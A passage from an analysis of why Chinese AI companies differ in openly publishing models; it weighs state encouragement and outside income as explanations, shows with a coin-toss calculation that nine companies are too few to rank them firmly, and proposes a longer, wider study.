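State encouragement probably has a large effect on how much Chinese companies publish overall, but it explains much less of the difference among these nine. It could explain more if officials start treating companies differently when they grant licenses. Outside income is the weakest explanation in its usual form, which is that giants publish more than startups because they have other revenue. The narrower claim that companies keep closed what they can sell is sound.

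Nine companies are too few to rank the explanations more firmly. Suppose each of five explanations gave a yes-or-no prediction for every company, and each prediction was a coin toss. Any one explanation would have a 46/512, or about 9%, chance of matching at least seven of the nine companies. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is 1 − (1 − 0.09)⁵, or about 38%. A fairly good fit can therefore easily arise by chance, and is even more likely if someone adjusts an explanation after seeing the data.

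The companies' decisions are also not independent of one another, because the companies hire from one another, copy one another's releases and answer to the same government. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 affected several of them at once, so their later decisions to open up are not entirely separate evidence. A better test would follow many more developers, including Alibaba, Zhipu and StepFun, over several years, and record each company's cloud business, funding and legal disputes before looking at what it published.
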